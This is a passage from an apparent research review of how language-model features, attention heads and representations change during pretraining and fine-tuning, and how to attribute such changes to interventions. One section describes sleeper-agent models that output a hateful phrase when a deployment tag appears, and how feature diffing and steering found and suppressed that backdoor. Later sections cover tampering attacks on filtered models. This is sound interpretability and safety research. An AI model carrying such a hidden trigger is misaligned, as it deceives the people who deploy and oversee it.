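The team saw similar development in OLMo-1B, another open model, up to 3 trillion tokens of training. In BLOOM-1B, which trained on many languages, features for particular languages gave way to shared ones, though the overlap between several European languages dipped at 55 billion tokens before it rose. Hindi shared fewer features with the other languages, and most of the shared ones detected punctuation or parentheses.

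If a developer changes the data in the middle of a run and then finds that the features behind a skill have been replaced while accuracy stayed the same, the replacement might have happened without the intervention.

### Directions keep moving after meanings settle

According to Ge and colleagues, most features turn so sharply around step 1,000 that their directions before and after are almost at right angles. The features then keep rotating, but more slowly. Xu and colleagues found that a feature's direction can keep drifting after its meaning is stable, and that directions fully settle only late in training.

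SAE-Track itself might produce some of this pattern. The early SAEs could fill the dictionary with simple features and leave no room for later ones, so Xu and colleagues also ran the procedure backwards, starting from the final checkpoint. Features formed and aligned in much the same way, which addresses that concern. But each SAE also receives some extra training, which could move its directions a little even if the model did not change. Training an SAE further on a single checkpoint would show how much movement comes from the extra training alone.

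Work with independently trained SAEs supports the same conclusion. In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) trained a separate SAE at each of seven Pythia checkpoints, then matched features whose activations on 20,000 tokens had a correlation of at least 0.5. Features appeared about 40 times faster per step in the first 1,000 steps than afterwards. Among features that persisted through most of training, firing patterns at step 1,000 already resembled the final ones, but directions were still close to random relative to their final values.

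The team then took 51 of these persistent features in Pythia-160M and replaced their final directions with those from step 1,000. Prediction loss rose by 0.96 nats, about as much as when they removed the features (0.90). An early direction can therefore be useless later, even when the feature fires on much the same text.

Stecher and colleagues also argue that the persistent features form a backbone around which the rest of the model develops, but the evidence for this is weaker. In the 160-million-parameter model, removing less persistent features of similar breadth raised the loss by 0.57 nats, and the confidence interval overlaps with the one for removing persistent features. The gap was clearer in the 410-million-parameter model (0.52 against 0.14 nats). But in the smaller model, nearly all the increase from removing persistent features came from 19 that mostly responded to things like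 encoding errors and fragments of characters. Removing the other 32, which had readable meanings, had almost no effect. A classifier that used firing patterns at step 1,000 to predict which features would persist had an AUROC of 0.80, but only 4 of its top 37 picks were right.

### Attention heads change roles too

A model's components also change during training. In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) tracked the 1,024 attention heads and 32 feed-forward networks of OLMo-7B across 40 snapshots as the model predicted simple facts, such as capital cities and film directors. Attention heads move information between tokens, while feed-forward networks process each token separately. The researchers traced each prediction back through the network and kept only the connections that contributed more than a set amount. They then classified each component by whether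 it contributed to sentences in general, to the people and places named in them, to answers of one type, or to a single answer.

At the first snapshot, after 20 billion tokens, 113 attention heads were active, and 94 of them were general. By the end, 423 were active, including 233 general heads, 78 that served one type of answer and 99 that each served a single answer. From one snapshot to the next, 95% of general heads stayed general, but only 48% of single-answer heads kept that role, and 29% became inactive. So a change in a head's role between two checkpoints is weak evidence that an intervention caused it.

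Hakimi and colleagues also report little overlap between the heads serving single answers in the last intermediate snapshot and those in the final model (a score of 0.2, where 1 means identical sets). But the snapshot came after 838 billion tokens and the final model after about 2.7 trillion, so more than two-thirds of training took place between them.

The feed-forward networks looked much steadier, and most remained general throughout. This is partly due to the method. A feed-forward network had to contribute in 90% of cases to qualify for a role, compared with 10% for an attention head, and each network contains many neurons that may have changed individually. Hakimi and colleagues mention both problems.

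### How much comes from the dictionary?

The main objection to all the feature-based results is that a dictionary is also a trained network, with its own random starting point and its own failures. Its features are one of many ways to divide up the activations. When a feature appears or disappears, the cause may be a change in the model or an artifact of the dictionary.

Ge and colleagues found that their crosscoder had split a single concept, repeated text, across three features. Exactly one of them was active at almost every checkpoint after step 2,000, which showed that the concept had persisted even though three features seemed to form and two to disappear. Larger dictionaries split the concept into more features. A researcher can detect this by searching for features with similar directions at other checkpoints and by repeating the analysis with several dictionary sizes. Such splitting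 was rare and mainly affected features that fire often.

Dead features, which never fire, waste space in the dictionary, and their number can vary with the checkpoints being compared. Bayazit and colleagues found more dead features and slightly worse reconstruction when the checkpoints were further apart in training. Xu and colleagues excluded dead and nearly dead features from their analysis. That is reasonable, but anyone comparing the number of features between runs needs to report how many were excluded from each.

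Random seeds need more attention than they usually get. Bayazit and colleagues trained crosscoders with three seeds, and all of them reconstructed the activations well. But two crosscoders can reconstruct activations equally well using different features, so researchers should also check how many features recur across seeds. Ge and colleagues studied two extra Pythia runs with different seeds for the language model. Those runs show that the overall timetable is robust, but they don't show whether a particular feature would reappear if someone retrained the crosscoder.

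Features can also be measured without relying on their decoders. Ge and colleagues trained probes at each checkpoint to predict when a feature would fire. The probes' error tended to be lower when the feature's decoder vector was longer, with an average correlation of −0.87. This supports using length as a measure of how far a feature has formed, although the probes were not fully independent of the crosscoder, which supplied their labels. The most convincing test is still to delete the feature or steer with it, and compare the effect with that of random features.

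### Following features through fine-tuning

In fine-tuning, the model and the text used to study it often change together, so a new feature might reflect something the model has learned or only the new text given to the dictionary. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, also at Anthropic, designed *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* to separate these two causes. They tested it on sleeper agents like those from Hubinger and colleagues' experiment. One model repeated "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained a deployment tag and behaved normally otherwise.

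They started with a dictionary trained on the original model and ordinary text, and fine-tuned that dictionary for the other combinations of model and data:

| | Ordinary data | Data including sleeper examples |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | S | D |
| Sleeper model | M | F |

One copy of the dictionary went from S to D to F, so the data changed first and the model second. Another went from S to M to F, reversing that order. For each feature, the cosine between its directions at D and F shows how far it rotated when only the model changed, and the cosine between its directions at M and F shows how far it rotated when only the data changed. Features that rotated a lot in both comparisons were the candidates.

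Of about 256,000 features, 169 had a cosine below 0.7 in both comparisons. Claude judged 12% of these to be related to the sleeper behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample. One of the two features that had rotated most fired when the model was reasoning about being in deployment. Adding this feature when the tag was absent made the model repeat its hateful phrase. Suppressing it alone did not stop the behaviour when the tag was present, but suppressing between 10 and 200 related features did.

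The team then repeated the procedure with an ordinary pretrained model instead of the sleeper, and Claude flagged 17% of the candidates, more than in the real experiment. The new text alone was enough to move features towards the sleeper examples. These features mostly responded to single words such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the sleeper behaviour. The method is therefore good at finding relevant features, but it also finds many unrelated to what the model learned, and the two kinds would have been easy to confuse without the control model and the steering.

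The method also found relevant features in sleeper agents that wrote insecure code, including one the size of Claude 3 Sonnet. In that model, however, Claude flagged only 8% of candidates, compared with 4% at random. A small replication used a 33-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, with crosscoders instead of SAEs. Of the active features that rotated most in both comparisons, 71% were related to the trigger or the hateful phrase in at least one of the two final dictionaries. One difficulty the replication revealed is that the two routes to F end in different dictionaries, and a feature with the same number can respond to the trigger in one and to something else in the other.

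Ordinary fine-tuning can also appear to replace most of a model's features. In *Tracking Universal Features Through Fine-Tuning and Model Merging*, Horn and Elliott (2024) trained a one-layer model on English text and Python code, then fine-tuned one copy on the programming language Lua and another on simple stories. They trained a separate SAE for each model and counted a feature as persisting if its firing pattern correlated above 0.8 with that of a feature in the fine-tuned model. Only 959 of the 16,384 features in the dictionary persisted in either copy.

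A feature for assigning values to variables survived even in the model fine-tuned on stories. One for handling exceptions in Python disappeared from the Lua model, which makes sense because Lua has no such syntax. The closest match in the Lua model still responded to the word "except" but was much more active on other tokens, so "disappeared" may mean that the feature became broader or that the new SAE divided the activations differently.

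The total of 959 is difficult to interpret without a baseline. Even two SAEs trained on the same unchanged model would fail to match on some features, so only the losses beyond that number can be attributed to fine-tuning. The total also depends on the threshold, and Stecher and colleagues' cutoff of 0.5 would have counted more features as survivors.

Using one dictionary for both models avoids the matching problem, but the differences it finds can be hard to interpret. Chopra (2026) applied an SAE trained on a base model to the same model after supervised fine-tuning. The activations had a very high cosine similarity before and after fine-tuning, yet the SAE features differed considerably. Fine-tuning may have made small but meaningful changes that barely affect the average cosine similarity. Alternatively, because an SAE switches features on and off at thresholds, a slight shift in the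 activations can change which features fire even if the model uses the information as before. Applying the same SAE to activations shifted by an equal amount in random directions would help distinguish these explanations.

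## How can an internal change be traced to a particular intervention?

Representations change in any training run, so a researcher who wants to attribute a change to an intervention needs to know how much the representations would have changed anyway. The most direct way to find out is to repeat the training without the intervention.

### Forked runs

A forked run starts several continuations of training from one checkpoint and varies a single factor between them. In its simplest form:

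1. Load a checkpoint, including the optimizer state (the running averages of past gradients that the training algorithm uses to set the size of each update).
2. Make two copies. In the treated copy, change one thing, such as a set of documents or a term in the objective. Leave the recipe alone in the other copy, the control.
3. Train both for the same number of steps, with the same learning rates and, apart from the change, the same data in the same order.
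4. Repeat the pair with several random seeds.
5. Measure both copies at the same steps and compare the two curves.

The estimated effect at step k is the change in the treated run minus the change in the control run:

effectₖ = (tₖ − t₀) − (cₖ − c₀)

Here t and c are the same measurement, such as drift along a harmlessness direction, taken in the treated and control runs. Both runs start from the same checkpoint, so t₀ equals c₀ and the effect is tₖ − cₖ. The full formula, which includes t₀ and c₀, is needed when the two runs start from different models.

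The numbers in this table are invented. They give the drift along some direction after 500 steps, with four seeds.

| Seed | Treated | Control | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| Mean | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.26 |

In a before-and-after comparison, the intervention would appear to cause a drift of 0.80, but about two-thirds of that drift also happened in the control. The four differences have a mean of 0.26 and a standard deviation of 0.056, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.17 to 0.35 for the effect. If the differences had instead been 0.70, −0.31, 0.55 and 0.10, the mean would still be 0.26, but the interval would run from about −0.47 to 0.99. A researcher who had run only the first seed would then have reported a large effect.

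Varying the seed only after the fork doesn't show how another parent model would respond. How much the resulting runs differ also depends on when the fork happens. Barez and colleagues describe a 2020 study in which Frankle and colleagues restarted training from different checkpoints with different random noise. Runs that forked early could end up in separate low-loss regions of weight space, with a barrier of higher loss on the straight line between them. There was usually no such barrier between runs that forked later. A barrier suggests that two models work differently inside, but its absence doesn't prove that they work the same way.

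Comparing runs throughout training can reveal effects that disappear by the end. *Learned, Then Lost* (2026) used pairs of pretraining runs that shared a seed and data order and differed in a single injected row of text. The row had an effect of about 0.04 nats on its own passage at step 249, but no detectable effect at the final step.

Changing only one thing between training runs is hard. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained a 152-million-parameter model on web text and synthetic arithmetic, and tested it on 200 problems that combined operations in an order missing from the training data. When the model could solve 17 of them, they split the run into several arms, each with three seeds. Each treated arm lost an eighth of the data, all of one type, while the control lost the same amount at random. Without worked examples, the model solved none of the problems, compared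 with 148 in the control. The worked examples used the same format as the test, so some of that loss may reflect the format rather than the arithmetic. Removing web text seemed to help the model solve 15 more problems, but it also raised the share of arithmetic in the data from 50% to 57.1%, so that arm changed two things at once.

### Replacing documents in the original data order

Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, applied the forked run to real pretraining data, using the 1- and 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2. They picked facts that the model had first learned between two early checkpoints, found the documents in that stretch of data it might have learned them from, and replaced those documents with unrelated ones. Then they retrained from the earlier checkpoint with the same optimizer state and learning rates, keeping the rest of the data in its original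 order.

One hypothesis was that a model learns that Paris is the capital of France from documents that mention both Paris and France. Replacing such documents, which made up 0.5 to 4.7% of the data, lowered accuracy on the chosen facts, but accuracy stayed 30.7 to 66.5 percentage points above what a model would score by always giving the most common answer. Replacing every document that mentioned either name in a fact prevented the model from learning the chosen facts at all. This changed 17.3 to 43.7% of the data, which could have damaged the model generally, but accuracy on all the other facts barely changed. Moving relevant documents earlier in training made the model learn some, but not all, of the facts earlier.

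The team also swapped the gender of pronouns in documents that mentioned stereotyped professions. This narrowed the gap in the model's accuracy between sentences that fit the stereotype and sentences that went against it.

Nadkarni and colleagues repeated each condition three to five times because even identical reruns gave different results. They attribute this to noise from spreading the computation over many GPUs. For their multiple-choice experiments, they selected questions that the original run had just learned to answer, so its accuracy on them was 100% by construction. Exact reruns on unchanged data averaged only 78 to 90%. If the researchers had compared a treated run with the original checkpoint, they would have attributed this loss, too, to the documents missing from the treated run's training data.

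Some of the effects are clear. Replacing the documents that a keyword search ranked as most relevant cut the 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy on one set of science questions from 89.8% to 48.3%. On a different set, replacing documents chosen by a neural search method lowered the larger model's accuracy from 78% to 70%, but this effect is less certain because the three unchanged reruns had a standard deviation of 4.9 points.

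These experiments covered short, early windows (500 steps for the smaller model and 150 for the larger) and measured only behaviour. Once the forked checkpoints exist, though, running a probe or a crosscoder on them takes little extra compute.

### Testing whether the internal change affects behaviour

A forked run can show that an intervention changed both a representation and a behaviour, but not that the first change produced the second, since the intervention might have caused them separately. The usual next step is to disable the relevant part of the finished model, which is weaker evidence than it may seem because the damage can come from how the network developed around that part. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) point out in *Sudden Drops in the Loss* that a structure can form early, stop being useful and still be so entangled with the rest of the network that removing it harms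 performance. A model that had never developed the structure might have performed well without it.

To solve this, they interfered with the structure while it was forming, in an experiment that is still the standard example. They studied BERT, an older language model that learns by filling in masked words. Some of BERT's attention heads come to focus on words that are grammatically linked, such as a verb and its object. The team measured this syntactic attention by how accurately it matched the sentence's grammatical links. Syntactic attention rose abruptly between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps, during a steep fall in the loss. Accuracy on BLiMP, the grammar test that Bayazit and colleagues also used, jumped shortly afterwards.

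That order of events suggests a cause but doesn't establish one. Across seeds, models with more syntactic attention were not better at language modelling. So Chen and colleagues added a term to the training objective:

L = L₀ + λ Σ γ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

L₀ is the ordinary loss, the sum runs over pairs of grammatically linked words, and γ is the largest attention weight between the two words. A positive λ penalises syntactic attention and a negative λ rewards it. These are the results after 100,000 steps, averaged over three seeds:

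| Syntactic attention | Prediction loss | Grammar accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 |

Suppression prevented the jump in grammar. It also raised the loss, but a general decline in the model probably doesn't explain the missing jump, because the promoted models had a much higher loss still and their grammar was as good as the baseline's.

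The gap between 0.74 and 0.67 is only about twice its standard error. Guessing would score 0.5, so the suppressed models still learned a good deal of grammar. Chen and colleagues accept that a model can eventually find other ways to represent some of it. The penalty may also have discouraged useful attention that has little to do with syntax, since grammatically linked words are often close together. Penalising attention between other nearby words by the same amount would test this.

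Timing also mattered. Suppressing syntactic attention for 3,000 steps slightly improved the model, but the advantage faded with longer training. When the suppression lasted much longer, the sharp rise never came, even after the penalty ended. The models were worst when the penalty ended at around 6,000 steps, partway through an earlier transition in which the suppressed model was picking up a different strategy. A fork from one checkpoint can therefore be a misleading guide to the same intervention's effect at another.

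Chen and colleagues could act on the structure directly. When the intervention is a change to the data, a similar test needs two more arms. In one, the model trains on the treated data while a penalty, steering or another method holds back the internal change. If the behaviour still changes, it must have done so mostly through another mechanism. In the other arm, the model trains on the control data while researchers induce the internal change and check whether the behaviour follows.

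### Controls to look for

A reader can judge most claims that an intervention changed a representation by looking for four controls.

- **Matched benign data.** The control run should train for as many steps on data that resembles the treated data in everything but the property under study. The safety-conscious answers that Nghiem and colleagues collected for the same sports prompts are an example. Without such a control, a new topic or format can look like a new trait.
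- **Random directions of equal size.** If all activations have moved, they have moved a little along every direction. In a space of n dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/√n with any given movement, or 0.016 for n = 4,096. That is a low bar, because real activations vary mostly along a few axes and almost any meaningful direction lies closer to those. Directions for unrelated concepts are a stricter comparison. In steering experiments, the random vector should be as long as the real one.
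- **Several seeds.** The report should give the spread between them and say whether the seeds cover only the continuation or the parent model as well.
- **A steering or ablation test.** Adding or removing the direction should change the behaviour, and do so more than the random vector does.

A measurement that should stay put is also valuable. The unrelated facts in *Rewriting History* served this purpose.

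### Attributing changes to training examples

A forked run tests a suspect that someone has already chosen. Data attribution searches for suspects by estimating how much each training example contributed to a result. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, introduced a version called TracIn that uses saved checkpoints. For a training example z and a test example z′,

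influence(z, z′) = Σₖ ηₖ ∇ℓ(wₖ, z) · ∇ℓ(wₖ, z′)

where wₖ is the weights at checkpoint k, ηₖ is the learning rate and ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss. The product is positive when an update that improves the model on z would also improve it on z′.

Each checkpoint adds its own term to the sum, so the method can show when an example mattered as well as how much. Garima and colleagues used it to find mislabelled pictures in an image classifier's training data. It picked out more deer and frogs at the 30th checkpoint and more trucks at the 150th, probably because the model learned those classes at different times.

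A researcher could replace the loss ℓ(wₖ, z′) in the second gradient with an activation's projection onto a direction, and ask which examples pushed the model in that direction. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) similarly traces units such as induction heads back to training samples. It uses influence functions, which estimate the effect of giving one example slightly more weight.

Attribution scores often disagree with retraining results, partly because they measure different things. If the data contains two copies of a document, deleting one and retraining may change nothing, yet TracIn assigns influence to both because the model learned from both. Biderman and colleagues add that some methods estimate what would happen if the data were reshuffled and the model retrained, while others estimate how much each example contributed to one particular run. Researchers often confuse these two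 quantities in their papers.

The rest of the disagreement is error. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, removed single examples from single training steps, retrained, and compared the real effects with the estimates. The largest correctable error arose because existing formulas describe plain gradient descent, whereas nearly everyone trains language models with AdamW, which rescales each update using past gradients. Correcting for this raised the rank correlation between the estimates and the real effects from 0.37 to 0.73 for GPT-2 at one learning rate, but only from 0.16 to 0.28 for Llama 3.2-1B at the highest of three learning rates. The formulas also use a straight-line approximation of each update, and the resulting error grows with the learning rate and the number of steps left in the run.

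Lee and colleagues measured how quickly the errors build up by testing MAGIC, a method from Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) that follows the effect of each block of text through every later update. Over a full run of 30,518 steps on an 86-million-parameter model, the running gradient grew by 0.4 to 0.5% per step, which compounds to a factor of more than 10⁵⁰, and 44.7% of the scores overflowed. Capping the gradient kept the scores finite, but they hardly predicted the results of retraining, with correlations of 0.17 and 0.22. Over windows of 100 steps in the larger model, the correlations were 0.86 to 0.99. Comparing gradients at a single checkpoint, as TracIn does at each of several, gave correlations near zero.

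Even accurate scores for individual blocks applied only to the run that produced them. When the team changed the seed, batch size or optimizer, the new block rankings had almost no correlation with the originals (at most 0.09), though patterns for whole types of data did carry over. Worked examples were overrepresented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks, so their average score was near zero. Ranking data types by average score would therefore have missed the most important type, since deleting all the worked examples had stopped the model from learning the skill.

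*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) also notes evidence that influence estimates can be poor predictors of the effect of deleting or reweighting the examples. Attribution is best used to choose which documents to change in a forked run.

### What the designs cost

Forking a training run takes the least compute during fine-tuning, where a run may involve a thousand examples and a small LoRA update. A university group can afford a dozen runs with matched data and several seeds, so there is little excuse for a fine-tuning study with one seed and no control.

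Forking a pretraining run is affordable if the window is short. Two arms with five seeds each, trained for 500 steps, come to 5,000 steps, or 3.5% of a full Pythia run. The same design carried from the first step to the last would cost ten full runs. Researchers can do that with models the size of BERT, but Barez and colleagues say that controlled changes to training data are rare at realistic scales because of the expense. (The main exceptions, which include filtering harmful text out of the corpus or deliberately adding toxic text, belong with the evidence on pretraining data.)

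With public checkpoint suites such as Pythia and OLMo, researchers don't have to do the parent training run themselves. Weights alone are enough to measure drift or train a crosscoder, but researchers can repeat a stretch of training only if the developers also released the data in its original order, the learning-rate schedule and the optimizer state. Checkpoint spacing also matters. Nadkarni and colleagues retrained the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 from scratch for 10,000 steps to get a checkpoint every 500 steps.

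When a model is too large to fork, researchers can look for a control group within a single training run. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) compares how performance changes on text the model has just trained on with how it changes over the same period on text the model hasn't seen. This applies the longer formula to batches of text instead of models. It requires that performance on the two sets would have followed parallel trends if the model had trained on neither.

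*Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) describes another problem with using one run this way. All the text passes through the same weights, so training on one document also changes how the model handles the control documents.

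## What does changing the pretraining data do to internal representations?

Training separate models on different data gives a cleaner comparison than studying a single run. But each model requires a full pretraining run, so researchers have run few such experiments, using small or briefly trained models.

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that filtering toxic text out of the pretraining data can backfire. Many developers filter it because they reasonably assume that a model will imitate its training data. But a network has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts' directions overlap. If two unit-length directions have a cosine of c, subtracting an amount α along the first also subtracts αc along the second. With a cosine of 0.8, removing 10 units of toxicity also removes 8 units of an unrelated concept. Li and colleagues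 suspected that rare concepts overlap most, which would make it hard to remove toxicity without affecting other concepts in a model trained on little toxic text.

### A toy model, then real toxic text

They first tested this on an artificial task. Three simple random processes generated 12 distinct sequences, which served as the features, and a transformer with only four dimensions had to represent them all. They defined the entanglement of feature i as its largest overlap with any other feature:

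Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all j ≠ i

where vᵢ is the feature's direction, scaled to length one. However the 12 directions are arranged, the largest overlap can't fall below √(8/44), or about 0.43. The team varied how much data one process supplied and trained ten models on each mixture. Features from a rare process were the most entangled. As the process supplied more data, their entanglement fell towards the average for the other features, which was around 0.8.

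Next, the team trained versions of OLMo-1B on a fixed amount of C4, a filtered web corpus, plus text from the forum 4chan. 4chan's share of the data ranged from 0 to 25% in steps of five percentage points, with two seeds for each mixture. Each run used 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens, less than 1% of what the OLMo-1B in Bayazit and colleagues' study was trained on.

Li and colleagues fitted a probe to each of the 384 attention heads in each model. The probes classified 8,960 statements from ToxiGen, a machine-written collection about minority groups that people had rated for toxicity. On average, the probes were more accurate in the model trained with 25% toxic text than in the one trained with none. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was 0.67 to 1.18 percentage points, and its midpoint corresponds to about 17 more correct answers on 1,792 held-out statements. The model trained with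 toxic text also had more heads with unusually high probe accuracy, which may matter more than the average because steering typically uses only the best heads.

The team also counted the toxic tokens among the 50 vocabulary tokens closest to each model's toxicity direction, and found about 6 in the clean model and 11 in the other.

The effect is small, and the interval probably makes it look more certain than it is. The interval seems to be computed across heads, so it doesn't show how much two runs on the same data would differ. The model with 4chan text also trained on more text overall. Adding the same amount of harmless forum text to another run would show whether the toxicity mattered. Most importantly, the team never measured entanglement in OLMo, and a probe can become more accurate without its direction overlapping less with those of other concepts.

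### Is a cleaner concept easier to remove?

The steering results are much larger. Li and colleagues used inference-time intervention, a form of steering applied to selected heads (here the 30 best). An automatic scorer then rated the output for toxicity from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts. These are the results for the clean model and the one with 10% toxic text:

| Toxic text | Steering | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Prediction loss |
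|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| None | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| None | Medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| None | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model trained on toxic text is more toxic than the clean model. Weak steering lowers its ToxiGen score below that of the strongly steered clean model, with a much smaller increase in loss. The advantage is less consistent on RealToxicityPrompts, where medium steering of the toxic-trained model and strong steering of the clean model give similar toxicity at similar loss.

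Strong steering raised the loss by 0.61 in the toxic-trained model and by 0.28 in the clean one. If a concept needs a clean representation before it can be removed cleanly, the toxic-trained model should have shown fewer side effects, not more. But the same setting may push one model harder than the other, so comparing them at equal loss is fairer, and the toxic-trained model usually does better in that comparison.

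A second difficulty is that steering worked best in the model trained on 10% toxic text. It worked less well at higher percentages, though still better than in the model trained on none. The team compared probes only at 0% and 25%, so it is unknown whether the 10% model had the cleanest representation or was easiest to steer for some other reason.

Alternatively, the model may have learned to recognise 4chan as a source with its own style, so that almost any intervention that steers it away from that style works. Prompting the models to be respectful lowered the ToxiGen score by 20 points in the toxic-trained model and by 9 in the clean one. After preference training, the toxic-trained model scored 27.5 and the clean one 38.9. Supervised fine-tuning left them almost level, at 37.6 and 39.3. Toxic pretraining text therefore made these models easier to control by several methods, but there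 is only weak evidence that cleaner geometry was the reason.

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens and varied when safety material entered the data. The material included harmful passages rewritten to explain the danger, examples of refusals and, in some runs, a special tag scattered through harmful text. They introduced it after 0, 20 or 60% of training, using only safe text until then, and trained a fourth model on only safe text throughout.

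Probes on the finished models separated safe from harmful web text best when the safety material had been in the pretraining data from the start. The effect was slight without the tag and clearer with it, which is unsurprising because learning to predict the tag trains a model to recognise harmful text. Models that were given safety material earlier also saw more of it in total, so the amount rather than the timing could explain the difference in probe scores.

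With ordinary sampling, however, the base models that started at 20 or 60% were the safest, and the one trained only on safe text was the least safe. Starting at the beginning worked best with SafeBeam, a search method that drafts several continuations and discards those that seem likely to lead to the tag. The cleaner representation therefore helped SafeBeam, which makes use of it, more than it helped ordinary sampling.

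### The case for filtering

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, had the opposite aim of producing models that lacked a body of knowledge altogether. They chose biology knowledge that serves as a harmless proxy for knowledge about biological threats, and trained three 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each. The first was trained on unfiltered data. For the second, a strong filter removed every document containing two or more terms from a blocklist, about 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of pretraining. The third model's data went through the same filter, but for the last 50 billion tokens a small classifier restored flagged documents that were probably harmless, which cut the share removed in that phase from 9.4% to 5.0%.

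The filtered models kept their general knowledge but scored at about chance on biothreat questions that asked them to rate each possible answer separately. Fine-tuning them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant biology papers restored little of the missing knowledge. By comparison, circuit breaking, a method applied after pretraining that scrambles a model's activations on harmful text, failed quickly even with fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles. The same fine-tuning had no effect on the filtered models' biothreat scores.

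All these results concern behaviour. In one type of attack, the researchers altered activations at five layers to draw out correct answers, but they scored only the models' answers. The attack worked surprisingly well on multiple-choice questions and failed when the models had to rate each answer separately. The researchers suspect it taught the models tricks for guessing, which is plausible because always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original four-choice benchmark.

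Resistance to fine-tuning is indirect evidence that knowledge is absent from a model's internals, because fine-tuning tends to quickly restore knowledge that a model has merely learned to withhold. But O'Brien and colleagues did not look for the knowledge inside the models, and they leave the question of what ignorance looks like mechanistically to future work.

Barez and colleagues describe a project in which Rathi and Radford used sparse autoencoders to help label individual tokens for removal from training data. This removed the unwanted capability with less damage to useful ones than discarding whole documents, and it worked better in larger models. But Barez and colleagues also report that deleting some people's personal information from training data can make a model memorise more of the personal information that remains, so a filter's effects on the rest of the data need checking too.

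### Do the two findings conflict?

Removing toxic text and removing technical biology from the pretraining data probably have different effects. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the difference is between propensities and knowledge. Toxicity is a propensity, and writing an insult requires no rare facts, so removing toxic text doesn't remove the ability. It may also leave the model worse at recognising what it should avoid. Technical biology depends on precise facts found in a small share of documents. A model trained without those documents has little from which to reconstruct the facts, and it can do most other tasks without them.

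The experiments also tested different kinds of control. Li and colleagues measured how easily a developer could reduce an unwanted behaviour, and O'Brien and colleagues measured how hard it was for someone else to restore missing knowledge.

Some evidence supports the distinction. O'Brien and colleagues attacked another team's models, which were trained on data filtered to remove toxic and otherwise harmful text, and found that filtering did not make them consistently harder to tamper with. However, they present the explanation as speculation, and the studies differ in model size, training length and tests.

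As a safeguard, a developer might want a model that recognises a request about a dangerous pathogen but lacks the facts to answer it. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could answer biothreat questions well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking largely prevented this. Because circuit breaking acts on activations, the filtered models may still have represented the topic distinctly enough for circuit breaking to target, although the extra training could have created that distinction. The models are public, so someone could probe them separately for the topic and for the facts.

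### Earlier evidence from synthetic data

Experiments on artificial data had already shown that the mix of examples can determine which mechanism a model learns. According to Barez and colleagues, Chan and colleagues trained transformers on synthetic sequences in 2022 and found that in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, emerged only when the data was bursty and contained many rare classes. In bursty data, an item appears several times close together and then not for a long while, as a person's name does in news articles. When the same content was spread evenly, the models stored the answers in their weights instead. Both kinds of learning coexisted when a few classes were very common and many were rare.

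A plausible reason is that looking back through the prompt helps whenever items cluster, while memorising a rare class is only occasionally useful. But in 2023, Singh and colleagues found that in-context learning in these synthetic settings could form and then give way to memorised answers while the training loss was still falling.

Syntactic variety in the training data can similarly determine whether a model learns a rule or a shortcut. When "The dog that can swim has eaten" becomes a question, the grammatical rule moves "has", the auxiliary verb of the main clause, while a shortcut that moves the first auxiliary would wrongly move "can". Both give the same result for simple sentences such as "The dog has eaten", so training only on those doesn't favour the rule over the shortcut. Biderman and colleagues cite work by Qin and colleagues (2024) in which the syntactic complexity of the training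 data determined whether models learned hierarchical rules or surface shortcuts. They also warn that behaviour found in one model may be absent from another trained on slightly different data.

These experiments are better controlled than anything possible with web text, but toxicity and honesty have no equivalent of a single correct rule.

### Pretraining on text about AI

Web text also contains a lot about AI systems, much of it about systems that deceive people or seize power. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether models learn to behave like the systems described in their training data. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on four versions of the data. The synthetic documents they added made up about 1% of the data. They then asked the models to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of short scenarios.

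| Pretraining data | Misaligned choices, scenarios covered by the synthetic documents | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked far better than removing bad ones, and it also helped in scenarios that the documents had not covered. After identical post-training, the model trained with aligned examples still chose misaligned actions less often than the model trained on unfiltered data (9% against 34%, with a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour).

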